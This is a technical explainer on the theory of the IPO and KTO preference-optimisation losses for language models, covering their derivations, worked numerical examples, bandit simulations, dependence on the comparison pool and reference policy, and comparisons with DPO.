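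Haldar and colleagues prove that the optimal implicit rewards never reverse the true order of the answers if higher ranks count relatively more towards the better collection, a condition their weights satisfy. The policy's probabilities keep this order only if beta is small enough to overcome the reference policy's bias. For example, if two neighbouring answers differ by 0.405 in optimal reward and the reference policy favours the worse one by 99 to 1, beta must be at most 0.088. The same limit applies to DPO with these numbers.

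The proof replaces Luce's axiom with the strong assumption that a fixed utility function determines every comparison, so only the drawing of answers is random. No such function exists in the example where 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, so the theorem doesn't apply to the disagreement that Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce describe with probabilities.

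## Theory and simulations of IPO: regressing the preference gap to a constant

IPO keeps the preference pairs but drops the log-odds scale that Plackett-Luce models share with Bradley-Terry. Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the method in October 2023. Their paper has no experiments on language models and supports IPO only with mathematics and a few very small simulations.

### The PsiPO objective

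IPO is one member of a family of objectives called PsiPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the comparison pool, the distribution that the answers in the preference data were drawn from. The formula leaves out the prompt because everything holds for each prompt separately. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much an increase in the preference probability is worth.

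For each answer $y$, the average of $\Psi$ over the pool is a single number, so it acts as a reward, and the optimum is the RLHF optimum for that reward.

Azar and colleagues recover RLHF and DPO by choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of $y$ over $y'$ equal the difference between their rewards, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(y')\big]$$

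The last term is the same for every $y$, so it can't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves the RLHF objective, which has the same optimum as DPO.

### Unanimous preferences cancel the penalty

The log-odds scale gives small changes near certainty the same weight as large changes near an even split. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, as does raising it from 99% to 99.3%. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite, so the finite KL penalty cannot offset the gain, and the optimal policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero for any value of beta.

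Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples of them often are. If 80% of people prefer A and a developer asks three of them, all three choose A about half the time. If the developer collects only one label, the sample always looks unanimous.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, but Azar and colleagues expect it to overfit less in practice. A reward model would need infinite scores to fit unanimous labels exactly. Regularised training underfits these labels and keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty still affects the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this unintended protection.

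### From the average win rate to a constant target

Any bounded $\Psi$ would keep the penalty effective. IPO uses the simplest one, the identity $\Psi(q) = q$, which gives the method its name. The reward of an answer is then its average win rate, the chance that people prefer it to an answer drawn at random from the comparison pool:

$$w(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big], \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

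*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as RLHF with a different reward. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the log-ratio gap between any two answers cannot exceed $1/\beta$, which is 10 nats when $\beta = 0.1$.

A developer could estimate $w$ with a model and run reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues derive a loss that needs neither. At the optimum, the log-ratio gap between any two answers is

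$$h^*(y,y') = \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\beta}$$

One way to find the policy is therefore to regress its gaps to these values, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h_\theta(y,y') - \frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The win rates are unknown, so the next step is to replace the difference $w(y)-w(y')$ with the recorded label $I$, which is 1 if the annotator preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. This looks wrong for a single pair because, if 60% of people prefer A to B and the pool contains the two equally often, the label averages 0.6 while the win rates differ by only 0.1.

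Over the whole pool the discrepancies cancel. When the squares are multiplied out, the target affects training only through its product with the gap, and the gap is a difference of two implicit rewards, $s(y) - s(y')$. Both versions of the target give the same average product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-s(y'))\,I\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2w(y)-1)\,s(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-s(y'))(w(y)-w(y'))\big]$$

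This works because the two answers come independently from the same pool, where the average win rate is one half. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out that the result depends on this particular reward and generally fails for others.

Finally, each recorded pair counts twice, once in each order. With the preferred answer first, the label is 1 and the target is $1/\beta$. With the rejected answer first, the label and the target are both 0. The average of the two squared errors equals, up to a constant, a single squared error with a target halfway between:

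$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

At a beta of 0.1, IPO's target log-ratio gap is thus 5 nats for every preference pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an expanded form of the loss. Multiplied by beta and without its constant, the loss for one pair is $-h_\theta + \beta h_\theta^2$. The first term pushes the gap up with constant strength, and the second pulls it back toward zero in proportion to its size. If the gap exceeds 5 nats, the loss pushes it back down, which never happens under DPO.

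### The 60/40 case

In the example with two answers, an even reference policy and a beta of 0.1, 60% of labels favour A. The average IPO loss is

$$0.6\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + 0.4\left(h + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Its minimum is at $h = (0.6-0.4)/(2\beta) = 1.0$ nat, so A gets about 73% of the probability, where DPO gives it 98%. Other levels of agreement show how the two scales diverge:

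| Share of people who prefer A | DPO gap (nats) | Probability of A, DPO | IPO gap (nats) | Probability of A, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.05 | 98% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 80% | 13.9 | 99.9999% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 99% | 46.0 | nearly 100% | 4.9 | 99.3% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 5.0 | 99.3% |

The first row overstates the difference between the methods, because beta doesn't mean the same thing in both. Near an even split, log-odds rise four times as fast as probabilities, so IPO with a beta of 0.1 behaves much like DPO with a beta of 0.4. DPO with a beta of 0.405 would also give A 73%. This may partly explain why Calandriello and colleagues saw IPO's score fall faster than DPO's as they raised beta. A comparison that uses the same beta for both losses mostly compares two strengths of regularisation.

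Changing beta does not remove the difference in the last row. When everyone prefers A, DPO gives it 100% at any beta. IPO gives it 62% at a beta of 1 and 51% at a beta of 10, so beta still controls the distance from the reference policy in IPO.

### Simulations with three answers

Azar and colleagues' simulations are bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a short list of actions. The actions stand for answers to a single prompt. The policy has one adjustable number per action, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Azar and colleagues trained the policy for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

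The first dataset has three actions and one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. For every value of beta, DPO converged to always choosing a. IPO kept some probability on all three actions when beta was large.

The IPO result is easy to verify by hand. The loss asks for a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ in all three pairs, which is impossible, because the gap between a and c must be the sum of the other two. Writing $u$ for the gap between a and b and $v$ for the gap between b and c, the loss is

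$$\left(u - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(v - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(u + v - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $u = v = 1/(3\beta)$. The neighbouring pairs fall short of the target and the outer pair exceeds it. The average win rates lead to the same answer: counting a comparison with itself as a draw, they are 5/6 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal probabilities are:

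| Beta | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |
| DPO, any beta | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.1, a common setting for DPO, IPO is also close to deterministic. Its advantage is that a developer can choose a milder result.

Three labels can also form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a. Azar and colleagues leave this dataset aside. By symmetry, all three actions have the same average win rate and the same Bradley-Terry reward, so the reference policy minimizes both losses.

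Hu and colleagues reused the set-up with preferences from a Bradley-Terry model with target probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With a beta of 0.00001, DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the first action. Hu and colleagues prove that lowering beta cannot make either loss recover the 60/30/10 split. They also prove that IPO's optimum returns to the reference policy as beta grows, even when each pair has one label. With such data, DPO's optimum does not depend on the reference policy.

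These results describe the minimum of the loss. Training three parameters for 18,000 steps gets close to it, but language-model training usually stops much earlier. Hu and colleagues note that early stopping, weight decay and the limits of the network keep a DPO policy closer to the reference than its optimum is. The simulations therefore show what DPO tends towards with more training, but not how far a typical run gets.

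### Checking two of the reported results

Another simulation uses four actions, some of which form a cycle. Each cell gives the chance that people prefer the action in that row to the action in that column:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| Action 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
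| Action 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Action 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

Azar and colleagues report that, at a beta of 0.1, IPO favours action 4, which beats every other action, while DPO favours action 1. They attribute DPO's choice to action 1's 99% win rate against action 2, which is a large advantage on the log-odds scale.

IPO's choice follows from the win rates. With a uniform pool and reference policy, IPO gives action 4 a probability of 78% and action 1 a probability of 12%. The result for DPO does not follow. When a Bradley-Terry model best fits its data, it predicts the same number of wins for each action as the data contain. If every pair appears equally often, a higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the rewards must have the same order as the total wins, which puts action 4 first. Its fitted reward is about 0.85 higher than that of action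 1, which at a beta of 0.1 means a gap of 8.5 nats and a probability above 99.9%.

The explanation also fails when the log-odds are averaged directly, as in the PsiPO objective, because action 4 averages 0.82 and action 1 only 0.60. Unequal sampling could produce the reported result, because the Bradley-Terry fit would put action 1 first if nearly all comparisons were between actions 1 and 2. Incomplete training might also produce it. The preferences in the matrix alone do not show that DPO and IPO disagree about the best action.

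The other doubtful result concerns an action, c, that never wins. The paper prints the dataset as two labels, a over b and b over a, and reports that DPO drives the probability of c towards zero while IPO lowers it gradually, depending on beta. But c appears in neither pair. Both losses depend only on the difference between the parameters for a and b, so the gradient for c's parameter is exactly zero. Since the two labels also balance each other, c stays near its starting probability under either loss.

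The printed dataset is probably a misprint. The text says that a and c are never compared, which would fit the labels a over b and b over c. With those labels and a uniform reference policy, DPO does drive the probability of c to zero, while IPO with a beta of 1 gives it 19%. The general point is sound and matters for language models, where most answers in a dataset appear only once. A rejected answer that appears once has never won, so DPO's optimum gives it a probability of zero.

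### Slight and strong preferences

IPO's gap of 1.0 nat in the 60/40 case comes from averaging many labels on the same pair. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so IPO sets the same 5-nat target whether people are almost evenly split on a pair or all agree. The finite target still prevents an infinite gap, but the gap no longer reflects the strength of the preference.

Generalisation can recover some of this information. A network that gives similar outputs for similar pairs cannot fit opposite labels on them, so it settles near the average, as the two-answer policy does. How well this works depends on the network and the data, which the theory of IPO doesn't cover. A more direct remedy is to estimate the preference probabilities with a preference model. Calandriello and colleagues use these estimates to weight the loss for both orders of a pair, so a pair with an estimated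 preference of 60% has a target gap of 1.0 nat at a beta of 0.1.

A preference label also doesn't indicate whether either answer is good. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou et al., 2026) distinguishes three cases: both answers are good, both are poor, or one is good and the other poor. Pushing the two answers apart makes sense only in the third case. If both are good, the policy should imitate both. DPO and IPO receive the same label in all three cases.

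### Dependence on the comparison pool

An average win rate depends on the opponents. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. A beats both of the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory. In a pool with equal shares of the three answers, however, B has the highest average win rate because of its easy victories over C:

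| Comparison pool (A, B, C) | Average win rates | IPO policy at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.57, 0.63, 0.30 | 33%, 65%, 2% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.52, 0.47, 0.37 | 55%, 33%, 12% |

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed pool of answers makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences, although for any particular set that has a Condorcet winner, some pool does. The proof relies on pools that contain more of the better answers, which a well-trained model would tend to produce. But even when majority preferences form a consistent order over all the answers, sometimes no pool makes IPO reproduce that order.

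Chen, He and colleagues prove that IPO gets the order right for every pool if preferences don't weaken with distance in the ranking, so that people prefer the first answer to the third at least as strongly as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition, but the size of IPO's gaps still depends on the pool. For answers with Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a beta of 0.1, IPO's gap between the first two is 2.04 nats with a uniform pool and 2.23 nats with a pool split 60%, 30% and 10%. DPO's gap is 10 nats in both cases.

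DPO is therefore less sensitive to the pool than IPO when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. When they do not, DPO's fitted rewards also change with the pool. In the example with A, B and C, DPO also favours B under balanced comparisons, because B has the most wins.

### Answers outside the comparison pool

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single optimum if the comparison pool contains every answer the reference policy can give. In their counterexample, the pool contains only two of three possible answers, so the loss fixes the ratio between those two but leaves the third answer's probability free. In the 60/40 case, a policy that gives A 73%, B 27% and an uncompared answer 0% has the same loss as one that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%.

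*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the related objection that IPO keeps the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to the reference policy's ratio, but doesn't keep either probability close to its reference value. The objection doesn't apply if the condition on the pool holds, because the ratios between all answers, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, then determine every probability. For a language model, the condition is far from holding, because a dataset with two answers per prompt covers almost none of the possible text.

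IPO shares this weakness with DPO, and the constant target doesn't address it. Sampling new answers from the policy during training does address it, because an answer that gains probability soon appears in a comparison. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to constrained problems and proves finite-sample guarantees. Its results for the online version hold without assumptions about how well a fixed dataset covers the possible answers.

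### The influence of the reference policy

IPO shifts the reference policy's log-odds by a limited amount, so a strong bias in the reference policy remains. If the reference policy assigns A a probability of only 1% in the 60/40 case, IPO raises it to 2.7%, while DPO at the same beta raises it to 37%.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, study this through ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. They prove that a policy with an IPO loss of zero still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference policy favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\beta)$ nats. At a beta of 0.1, that means odds of more than 148 to 1. Two 100-token answers reach these odds if the reference policy gives the tokens of the rejected answer only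 about 5% more probability on average.

Most of the released models that Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested had ranking accuracies below 60% on common datasets, but those models were trained with RLHF or DPO, not IPO. For IPO, they suggest a larger margin or one that varies with the reference policy's error on each pair. They also warn against treating ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since people often prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens.

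IPO has the opposite problem when the reference policy is already right. If the reference policy gives A 60%, matching the split in opinion, IPO at a beta of 0.1 still adds its 1.0 nat and moves A to 80%. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any setting of a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, that improves the trained policy on prompts where the reference policy is wrong also makes it worse on prompts where the reference policy already matches people's preferences. They propose a loss, TYPO, that fits the policy's own probabilities to the observed shares and adds a separate penalty for leaving the reference policy. In their simulation, TYPO recovered the 60/30/10 split.

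Whether this counts against IPO depends on the developer's goal. It matters if the model is meant to reflect the spread of opinion, but the move from 60% to 80% is an improvement if the goal is to give the most popular answer as often as possible.

### Online IPO and self-play

Calandriello and colleagues study what happens when the comparison pool is the policy itself. In online IPO, the current policy generates both answers, a preference model labels them, and the loss keeps its usual form. The gradient ignores the policy's effect on which answers appear. Training is at rest when

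$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $p(y \succ \pi)$ is the chance that people prefer $y$ to an answer from the policy. The policy now appears on both sides.

This condition describes a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, and its payoff is the probability that its answer wins, minus beta times its policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, plus beta times the opponent's divergence. A policy that satisfies the condition is the best response to itself, so the game is in equilibrium when both players use it. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average update of online IPO points in the same direction as the update from self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against a copy of itself.

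In the example where A narrowly beats B and C, and B always beats C, the equilibrium at a beta of 0.1 with a uniform reference policy gives A 64%, B 31% and C 5%, whereas IPO with a uniform pool gave B 65%. As the policy learns to avoid C, C appears less often in the pool, so B's wins over C add little to B's win rate. The result in the 60/40 case stays the same, because with only two answers their win rates differ by 0.1 for any pool.

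IPO-MD samples answers from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The mixture multiplies the current policy's probabilities raised to the power $1-m$ by the reference policy's raised to the power $m$, then rescales. Setting $m$ to 0 gives online IPO, and setting it to 1 compares answers from the reference policy only. At a fixed point of training, the mixture itself is the Nash equilibrium of the game with beta increased to $\beta/(1-m)$, so a beta of 0.1 becomes 0.133 when $m$ is 0.25. In practice, Calandriello and colleagues mix the two models' predictions token by token, which only approximates the theoretical mixture.

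Online DPO lacks this connection to the game. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it still has the RLHF optimum as a resting point, so its gap in the 60/40 case is still 4.05 nats. With two answers, its resting point matches the Nash equilibrium only if people are evenly split between them.

### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, where the latest policy generates the next set of answers and sometimes becomes the next reference policy. Chen, He and colleagues analyse this process with IPO and find two ways it can go wrong.

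If each new policy becomes the next reference policy, small advantages add up. In the 60/40 case at a beta of 0.1, each round adds 1.0 nat to A's log-odds, so over five rounds A's share rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and finally 99.3%. The bound on IPO's gap applies to one round only. Keeping some weight on a fixed reference policy stops the growth, but the policy can still end up close to deterministic if beta is small.

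Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, and each round uses only answers from the latest policy. With a fixed uniform reference policy, Chen, He and colleagues' condition implies that the policy oscillates when beta is below about 0.058. If the reference policy mostly follows the latest policy, with a weight of 0.9, the policy oscillates even at a beta of 0.1. Choosing A, B and C equally often is still a Nash equilibrium, but a policy trained to completion against its predecessor overshoots it. The online training that Calandriello and colleagues describe changes the policy a little at a time, which reduces the overshoot.

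To see whether such patterns arise in realistic preferences, Chen, He and colleagues built small preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators scored answers on several qualities. For every pair among four answers to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 in which preferences strengthen with distance in the ranking. They then applied the formula for IPO's optimum to each table 3,000 times. As beta fell or the process relied more on its own output, policies oscillated more on the cyclic tables and became more concentrated on the others. The simulations used no language model, and choosing a quality at random for each pair makes cycles more likely than a single consistent judge would.

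### Regressing to rating differences

When annotators or a judge model have rated the answers, the squared loss can use a target that varies from pair to pair. Viano and colleagues add the ratings to the RLHF reward and derive RIPO (Ratings IPO). Dividing its loss by $\beta^2$ shows the change from IPO:

$$\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta} - \frac{\Delta}{\beta_1}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rating of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\beta_1$ is a setting that should be small if the ratings are reliable. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.5$, a rating difference of 0.1 gives a target of 5.2 nats and a difference of 3 gives 11 nats. Because the constant remains, two answers with equal ratings still have a target of 5 nats.

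An earlier method called Distilled DPO drops the constant and regresses $\beta h_\theta$ to $\Delta$. Equal ratings then give a target of zero, so the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two answers. Viano and colleagues' ML-RDPO adds this squared error to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta - \beta h_\theta)^2}{2V}$$

$V$ is the assumed variance of the errors in the rating differences. For a rating difference of 1, a variance of 1 and a beta of 0.1, the optimal gap is 12.3 nats, compared with 10 from the rating alone and infinity from the label alone. The two terms can use different pairs, so a developer does not need both a rating and a label for every pair.

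Ratings can also reduce the amount of data needed. Known guarantees for methods that learn from labels alone worsen exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential dependence for ML-RDPO and for RDPO, a version of RIPO with a logistic loss, and that some error in the ratings is tolerable. But a rating difference doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are poor, because scores of 9 and 8 produce the same target as scores of 2 and 1.

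## Theory of KTO: learning from answers marked desirable or undesirable

Unlike preference pairs, labels such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down can mark both answers to a prompt as good. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a loss for such labels in *KTO*, basing its shape on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk.

### Prospect theory's value function

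A gamble that wins $100 with a probability of 80% and loses $100 otherwise is worth $60 on average. Most people would give it up for much less, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out. Prospect theory explains this with a value function, which measures every outcome $z$ from a reference point $z_0$:

$$g = z - z_0, \qquad v = \begin{cases} g^{\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (g \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (g < 0) \end{cases}$$

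In experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman found a median exponent $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a median loss coefficient $\lambda$ of 2.25. With these values and a reference point of $0, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5. A gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than twice as much because of diminishing sensitivity. A loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, so it hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases, which is loss aversion. The gamble above has a value of 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1, the same as a certain gain of about $30.

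The full theory also has a weighting function, because people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. A 20% chance of the top prize might feel like 30%. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this function out, arguing that people don't see the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers. Liu and colleagues later added it back in variants of DPO and KTO that clip each token's log-probability ratio and regularly update the reference model.

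### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a class of human-aware losses, which have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward multiplied by a fixed factor, $Q$ is a distribution over answers that supplies the reference point, and $v$ is any non-decreasing function. The coefficient $a$ can be any nonzero number, and $C$ is a constant for the dataset. Only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference policy.

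DPO qualifies because the rejected answer can serve as the reference point. If $Q$ puts all its probability on $y_l$, the fixed factor is $\beta$, the value function is $\log\sigma$ and the coefficient is −1, then the result is the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$. The proof treats the rejected answer as part of the prompt so that each pair can have its own reference point. The clipped loss used in PPO also qualifies. The construction used for DPO fails for IPO, because the value would decrease once the log-ratio gap exceeded $1/(2\beta)$.

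The definition is loose. It requires neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion, so even a straight line counts as a value function, and membership of the class is weak evidence that a loss describes people well. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods and say they do not mean to suggest that a simple loss fully captures human behaviour.

DPO's value function is loss-averse. Compared with a gap of zero, $\beta h = 3$ raises the value by 0.64 and $\beta h = -3$ lowers it by 2.36. But its sensitivity to losses grows as they get larger, while in prospect theory it diminishes.

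### Building the KTO loss

KTO first subtracts the reference point $z_0$ from the implicit reward $s_\theta(y)$, which gives a gain or a loss, measured in nats.

KTO then converts this distance into a value. Prospect theory's power function makes training numerically unstable because its slope is infinite at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace it with the logistic function, which also flattens out in both directions but stays between 0 and 1. A larger beta makes it flatten sooner. In DPO, beta comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. KTO's loss has no such penalty, and its beta represents a person's attitude to risk.

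Finally, each class of answers gets a weight, $\lambda_D$ for desirable and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - s_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

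where $\lambda_y$ is the weight of the answer's class. The first term keeps the loss from going below zero and has no effect on training. The loss falls when desirable answers rise above the reference point and undesirable ones sink below it.

### The reference point

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy for the prompt, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers. This choice would solve the problem of the incomputable sum $Z(x)$. For the RLHF optimum, the implicit reward is $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Its average over the policy's answers contains the same $\log Z(x)$, so subtraction gives

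$$\beta\big(s^*(y) - z_0\big) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

An answer would count as a gain if its reward exceeded the average for that prompt.

Computing the exact value would require sampling many answers during training, which is slow. KTO instead uses the prompts and answers already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the answer to the next one, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero:

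$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of examples and the last prompt takes the first answer. If three mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, the reference point is 0.3 for all three examples. The correctly matched answers would be a poor basis for the estimate, because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples and their implicit rewards are unusually large.

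The estimate is biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. Clamping it at zero reduces its variance and keeps it from being negative, which a KL divergence never is, but raises its average. Using mismatched answers can also lower it, if the policy learns to avoid an undesirable text whatever the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that people's reference points are biased too, towards outputs they have recently judged. This analogy is weak because the estimate is computed from answers paired with the wrong prompts.

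Using one number per batch also means that the cancellation above no longer holds, because $Z(x)$ differs from prompt to prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) criticises KTO for treating $Z(x)$ as constant across the batch.

KTO excludes the reference point from the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer the intuition that a policy which bluntly raises the reward of desirable answers makes no progress, because the KL term rises too. This describes the value of the loss, but no part of the gradient lowers the divergence. The reference point only shifts each example along the logistic curve, which changes the size of that example's gradient.

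When developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the desirable answers, KTO's estimate quickly approaches zero, so they can fix it at zero to save computation. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, instead use the average implicit reward of the batch's answers, each paired with its own prompt. Their models refine a whole text in parallel, so exact log-probabilities are intractable and mismatched pairs require extra computation. This average depends on the mix of labels. With one desirable answer at +2 nats and nine undesirable ones at −2, it is −1.6, whereas KTO clamps its estimate so that it can't be negative.

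### One desirable and one undesirable answer

Suppose beta is 0.1, both weights are 1 and the reference point is 2 nats. A desirable answer with an implicit reward of 12 nats lies 10 nats above the reference point, so its value is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and its loss is 0.27. An undesirable answer with an implicit reward of −28 nats lies 30 nats below the reference point, so its value is $\sigma(3) = 0.95$ and its loss is 0.05.

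The gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta d)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad d = s_\theta(y) - z_0$$

with a minus sign for desirable answers, so that training raises their probability, and a plus sign for undesirable ones. The desirable answer in the example has a gradient weight of 0.1 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.020 and the undesirable one has 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0045. The largest possible weight is $\beta/4$, here 0.025. Every answer has this weight at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and all distances are zero.

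### Class weights and loss aversion

Feedback from users is rarely balanced. For $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. This range comes from experiments in which a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on imbalanced samples from three datasets of mostly human feedback, and an even ratio worked best on UltraFeedback, whose answers were rated by AI.

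Reweighting changes how much approval an answer needs before KTO makes it more likely. Suppose a share $q$ of the users who label an answer approve of it. KTO raises the answer's probability if $q\lambda_D$ exceeds $(1-q)\lambda_U$. With equal weights the threshold is 50% approval, but with $\lambda_D = 10$ and $\lambda_U = 1$ it is only 9%. An answer that 80% of users reject would then gain probability, because its approval rate is above the dataset's average.

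The default weights are equal, and the recommended range gives desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones, so these settings contain no loss aversion. A loss coefficient of 2.25 would correspond to a desirable-to-undesirable weight ratio of 0.44, well below the range. Ethayarajh and colleagues think gains matter more on most benchmarks because these reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

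With KTO's default weights of 1 and 1, a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down at the same distance from the reference point have equally strong gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives these defaults, but also says that KTO penalises bad text more strongly than it rewards good text. The method's name suggests this asymmetry because Kahneman and Tversky are known for the idea that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

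Even unequal weights would only approximate loss aversion. Prospect theory gives extra weight to outcomes below the reference point, but KTO assigns weights by label, so a desirable answer keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its implicit reward is below the reference point. The two weightings match only once training has moved every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. KTO does keep prospect theory's reference point and its diminishing sensitivity on both sides of that point. Whether people are loss-averse about text is a separate empirical question.

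### Vanishing gradients: noise and underfitting

The current version of the KTO paper, which revises the proofs, contains three theoretical results. The most useful in practice is that an example's gradient approaches zero as its implicit reward moves far from the reference point in either direction, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. At a beta of 0.1, a desirable answer 30 nats below the reference point has 18% of the maximum weight, and one 60 nats below has 1%. The Mallows pairwise loss in RCPO also has this bell-shaped weighting, but DPO's loss does not.

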